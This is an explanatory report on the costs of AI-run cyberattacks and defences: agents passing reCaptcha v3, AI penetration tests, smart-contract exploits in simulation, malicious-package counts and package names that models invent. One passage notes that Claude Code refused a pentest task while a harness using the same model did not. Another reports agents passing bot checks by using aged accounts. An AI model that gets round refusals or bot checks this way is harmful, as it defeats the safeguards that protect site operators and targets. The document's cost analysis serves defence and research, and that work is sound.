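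Many sites now use checks without a puzzle. Google's reCaptcha v3 gives each visitor a score based on signals such as the browser and its history. Ousat and colleagues found one of the four main systems on roughly 36,000 websites, and 67% of those sites used reCaptcha v3. The solving services got past it only 23% of the time on average. AI agents passed when they worked in an ordinary Chrome browser with a long-used Google account, and failed with a new account. All four language models did equally well here, with agents receiving a high score whenever they submitted the form.

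This moves the cost from q to a, because the attacker can use one account with a convincing history for many attempts. Ousat and colleagues recommend tying the score to a physical device, which is harder for an attacker to copy. That would make fake visitors more expensive, but it would also cause problems for people who share a computer or use an unusual browser.

*Proof-of-Agentness* (October 2026) examines whether a website could use a reverse CAPTCHA to verify that a visitor is an AI agent. The proposal aims to reserve the site's capacity for useful agent work and keep out scripts, which can repeat requests for almost nothing. If passing the check requires a language model, each of a script's requests costs as much as a model call, but this would do nothing against an attacker who already uses agents.

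### What AI-run attacks have cost

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) is the closest comparison with human attackers. Ten professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. A version of ARTEMIS, the researchers' own system, came second. It used a mix of models and cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 given for a professional. The paper's summary cites $18 an hour for ARTEMIS, but that version came seventh.

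The agents compare better on cost per valid finding. Assuming each professional worked the full ten hours, a valid finding cost about $87 on average, compared with about $66 for the more expensive version of ARTEMIS and $30 for the cheaper one. Nearly half of the cheaper version's findings were wrong. That would bother a paying client but may not matter much to an attacker, since trying a false lead takes little more than computing time.

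The study also shows that a model's refusals can offer little protection. Claude Code refused the task, but ARTEMIS, which used the same Claude model, did not.

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) reports a much lower cost for a smaller job. Its system took over four of the five machines in a practice network for about $28.50.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, measured what an attacker would have earned, which neither earlier study did. They tested agents on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move cryptocurrency, so the value of a flaw is the money someone could take through it. In October 2025 they ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. All the attacks took place in a simulation.

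A run cost $1.22 on average, and two runs succeeded. No accounts were necessary, so a/n is zero, and one success cost

$1.22 / (2/2,849) ≈ $1,738.

The average success was worth $1,847, leaving a profit of $109. That margin is very thin and is based on two cases. The better flaw was worth about $2,500, so if the agent had found only that one, it would have lost almost $1,000.

The trend across models matters more than the profit. Over four generations of Claude models, the number of tokens needed for a successful attack fell by about 70%. If the cost per run fell by as much and the success rate stayed the same, each successful attack would cost about $520. Better models can also take more money through the same flaw. In one simulated case, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by attacking every pool of money with the flaw.

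An attacker can also spend more on each attempt. In AISI's tests of hacking skills, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If, for example, a $10 run succeeds 20% of the time and each doubling adds 10 points, a success costs $50 with $10 runs, $67 with $20 runs and $100 with $40 runs. An attacker who doesn't care which company they break into therefore gets more for their money by trying many companies briefly, while someone after one particular company has to pay the higher price.

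### Whether a human expert is still cheaper

AISI also has a harder test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In its tests of models released up to February 2026, the best run completed 22 steps. AISI later reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

Bowley calculated in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that a human expert would still do this job more cheaply and reliably than Mythos. That comparison depends heavily on the price of a run. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) says that an early estimate of $12,500 priced every token at the rate for text the model writes. Most of what an agent processes is text it reads, which is cheaper. In July, AISI calculated that such runs cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

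AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours, or $1,200 at $60 an hour. A model that succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts is cheaper than the expert if a run costs less than $720, and one that succeeds in 3 of 10 is cheaper if a run costs less than $360. The expert is therefore far cheaper if a run costs $12,500, and the model is far cheaper if it costs $85. The $85 figure is for older models than the two that finished, so the comparison isn't exact, but a run would have to cost more than four times that much for GPT-5.5 to be more expensive than the expert.

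The simulated network has no defenders, and the attacker starts inside it. The university's IT staff knew about the other test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. Real attackers are more likely to get caught, which lowers both n and s. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which compares agents with people, concludes that future tests probably need active defenders because simpler tests have become too easy for agents. Its title points to another saving, since an attacker who used to need an expert may now need only an agent and someone to start it.

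### What the malware counts show

If agents made attacks on registries much cheaper, one would expect more malicious packages. Sonatype (2026) counted 21,764 in the first quarter of 2026, or one every six minutes. That sounds like a flood, but it was a quiet quarter by Sonatype's own figures:

| Quarter | New malicious packages |
|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 16,279 |
| July–September 2025 | 34,319 |
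| October–December 2025 | 394,877 |
| January–March 2026 | 21,764 |
| April–June 2026 | about 450,000 |

The first figure comes from ITPro's *Developers face a torrent of malware threats* and the second from Sonatype's *Open Source Malware Index Q3 2025*. The last is the 1.8 million in Sonatype's *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* minus Sonatype's running total at the end of March, which works out to one package every 17 seconds.

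A few campaigns cause these jumps. Sonatype's *Open Source Malware Index Q4 2025* attributes most of that quarter's increase to a single automated campaign, and 99.8% of the packages were on npm. The npm token-farming flood, which a simple script could produce, made up more than 100,000 of them.

The security company ReversingLabs has much lower numbers. It reported 73% more malicious packages in 2025 than in 2024 (ReversingLabs, 2026). On PyPI, however, the number fell by 43%, from 1,575 to 891, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). The total still rose because npm made up nearly 90% of it, and detections there more than doubled to 10,819, as ReversingLabs' *RL SSCS Report 2026* (2026) shows.

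The 73% rise also followed a steep fall. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, reports that ReversingLabs found over 70% fewer simple look-alike packages in 2024 than in 2023, and over 85% less malware on PyPI. ReversingLabs suspects that two-factor login and closer monitoring caused the drop. If so, ordinary defences reduced the number of attacks on PyPI for two years in a row, while AI models were improving quickly.

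That decline seems to have ended. OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* found malware on PyPI and npm growing at similar rates from January to May 2026. Sonatype's percentages imply about 3,900 malicious packages on PyPI in the first quarter and 7,500 in the second, though Sonatype classed more than 40% of the second-quarter packages as "potentially unwanted applications", which may be a nuisance rather than an attack. Both quarterly totals are higher than the roughly 2,800 malware reports that Larson counted for a whole year.

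Security companies' counts of malicious packages differ widely. For 2025, ReversingLabs' figures imply about 12,000 and Sonatype's about 440,000, while JFrog counted 171,592, according to a summary on daily.dev. Presumably the counts differ mainly because some include spam. All three companies sell protection against malicious packages, so they have little reason to prefer a low number. Cisco Talos says the number of malware warnings GitHub published rose by 69% in 2025, which is at least close to the growth rate in ReversingLabs' figures.

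These counts don't show how much AI contributed, because whether a person or an AI wrote a package can't be determined from the package itself. They also give a worthless spam package the same weight as the poisoned LiteLLM release, and Sonatype warns that volume alone is a poor measure of risk. Its percentages imply only about 460 malicious packages on RubyGems from April to June 2026, although researchers counted more than 2,000 from AI agents in May. A flood that closed a registry to new users for four days is a tiny share of a total of 450,000.

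### Package names that AI models invent

A victim's own use of AI can also raise an attacker's success rate. Coding assistants often choose and install packages without anyone checking them, much as FutureSearch's code editor did with LiteLLM.

Models also sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for an assistant to recommend it again. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. About 5% of the packages that commercial models recommended didn't exist, compared with about 22% for open models. The models recommended more than 205,000 different names of nonexistent packages.

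When the researchers repeated some of the prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names came up every time. This repetition makes the mistakes useful to an attacker, who can find the names by asking the same models the same questions.

Those models are now old, and current ones very likely invent far fewer packages. Current agents can also look up a package name in the registry before installing it. This catches an invented name only until somebody registers it, after which the lookup finds a real package.

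A cooldown helps less here than against a poisoned release, because the attacker can leave the package online for a month before anyone installs it. OpenSourceMalware points out that a cooldown can be useless against look-alike names, and the same applies to names that models invent. A registry could collect invented names by running popular models itself, then flag any new project that uses one. This would work much like PyPI's check for misspellings and would need the same human review.

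### What the defenders pay

Reviewing junk packages costs far more than producing them. At $60 an hour, the 167 hours needed to review the RubyGems packages would cost $10,000. A script with 200 accounts at $0.26 each could publish 2,000 packages for $52. Using an agent at $0.38 per package would raise the attacker's cost to about $800. An attacker who only wants to waste reviewers' time would therefore do better with a script than with agents.

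AI can also lower defenders' costs, though reviewers' time would still be the main expense. Checking 2,000 packages would cost about $2 at the price of the best skill detector for ClawHub. At that detector's false-positive rate of 6.3%, PyPI's 900 new projects a day would produce 57 false alarms, which would take reviewers nearly five hours to check at five minutes each.

Logs are more expensive to read than packages because there are so many of them. *BlueSTAR* estimates that running all the logs from one eight-minute attack through Claude Opus 4.7 would cost $560. Doing this continuously would cost $37 million a year. If ordinary software first filters the logs down to a short list of suspicious signals, the cost falls by a factor of about 18,000, to around 3 cents per attack. But the model then receives only what the filter lets through, so a mistake in the filter can hide an attack completely.

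Vulnerability reports have become another burden on reviewers. Many software projects invite outsiders to report security flaws, and some pay for valid reports. A language model can write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist, and an expert may need hours to refute it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used download tool curl, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of the reports that year were AI-generated junk and only about 5% described a real vulnerability.

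At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports. In the cost model, this lowers v, because someone who sends hundreds of junk reports in the hope of one payment no longer has a reason to. The change also takes money from researchers who find real flaws, some of them with AI. A small refundable deposit for each report would discourage junk while keeping the rewards, but it would put off people who can't easily pay across borders.

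### Attackers or defenders

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI favours attackers. Attackers can try so many targets that even a low success rate is profitable, and the cost of each attempt keeps falling. The smart-contract results support this, since two successes in 2,849 attempts were just enough to make the attacks profitable. Attackers can also ignore false alarms and broken systems, while a defender who installs a bad fix may take down a service that people depend on.

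The argument is weaker for attacks that need many accounts. Cheaper models reduce q but not the price of phone numbers. As q falls, a/n makes up more of the total, so sign-up checks and fast bans become more effective against agents. An attacker with stolen access tokens or an established account avoids much of this cost.

*Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a summary of AISI's work, argues that defenders have a lasting advantage because they can choose what an attacker will find, if they keep up basic security and use AI themselves. They have their own source code and can test it before release. A contract's developer could have run the same check as Xiao and colleagues for $1.22, while an attacker had to spend $1,738 to find one vulnerable contract.

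For the developers as a group, this advantage is smaller than it looks. If all 2,849 had checked their contracts, they would have spent $3,476 to protect $3,694, so the check barely pays for them too. A registry or model hub can do better by checking a popular package once for everyone who uses it. Scanning the hub's own servers has the same benefit, because a single flaw there can expose every customer.

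Someone also has to act on the results. Xiao and colleagues tried to warn the developers of both vulnerable contracts. The developer of one didn't reply, and a volunteer eventually rescued the money in it. The researchers found no way to contact the developer of the other, and a real attacker used the same flaw to take about $1,000 from it four days after the agent's discovery.
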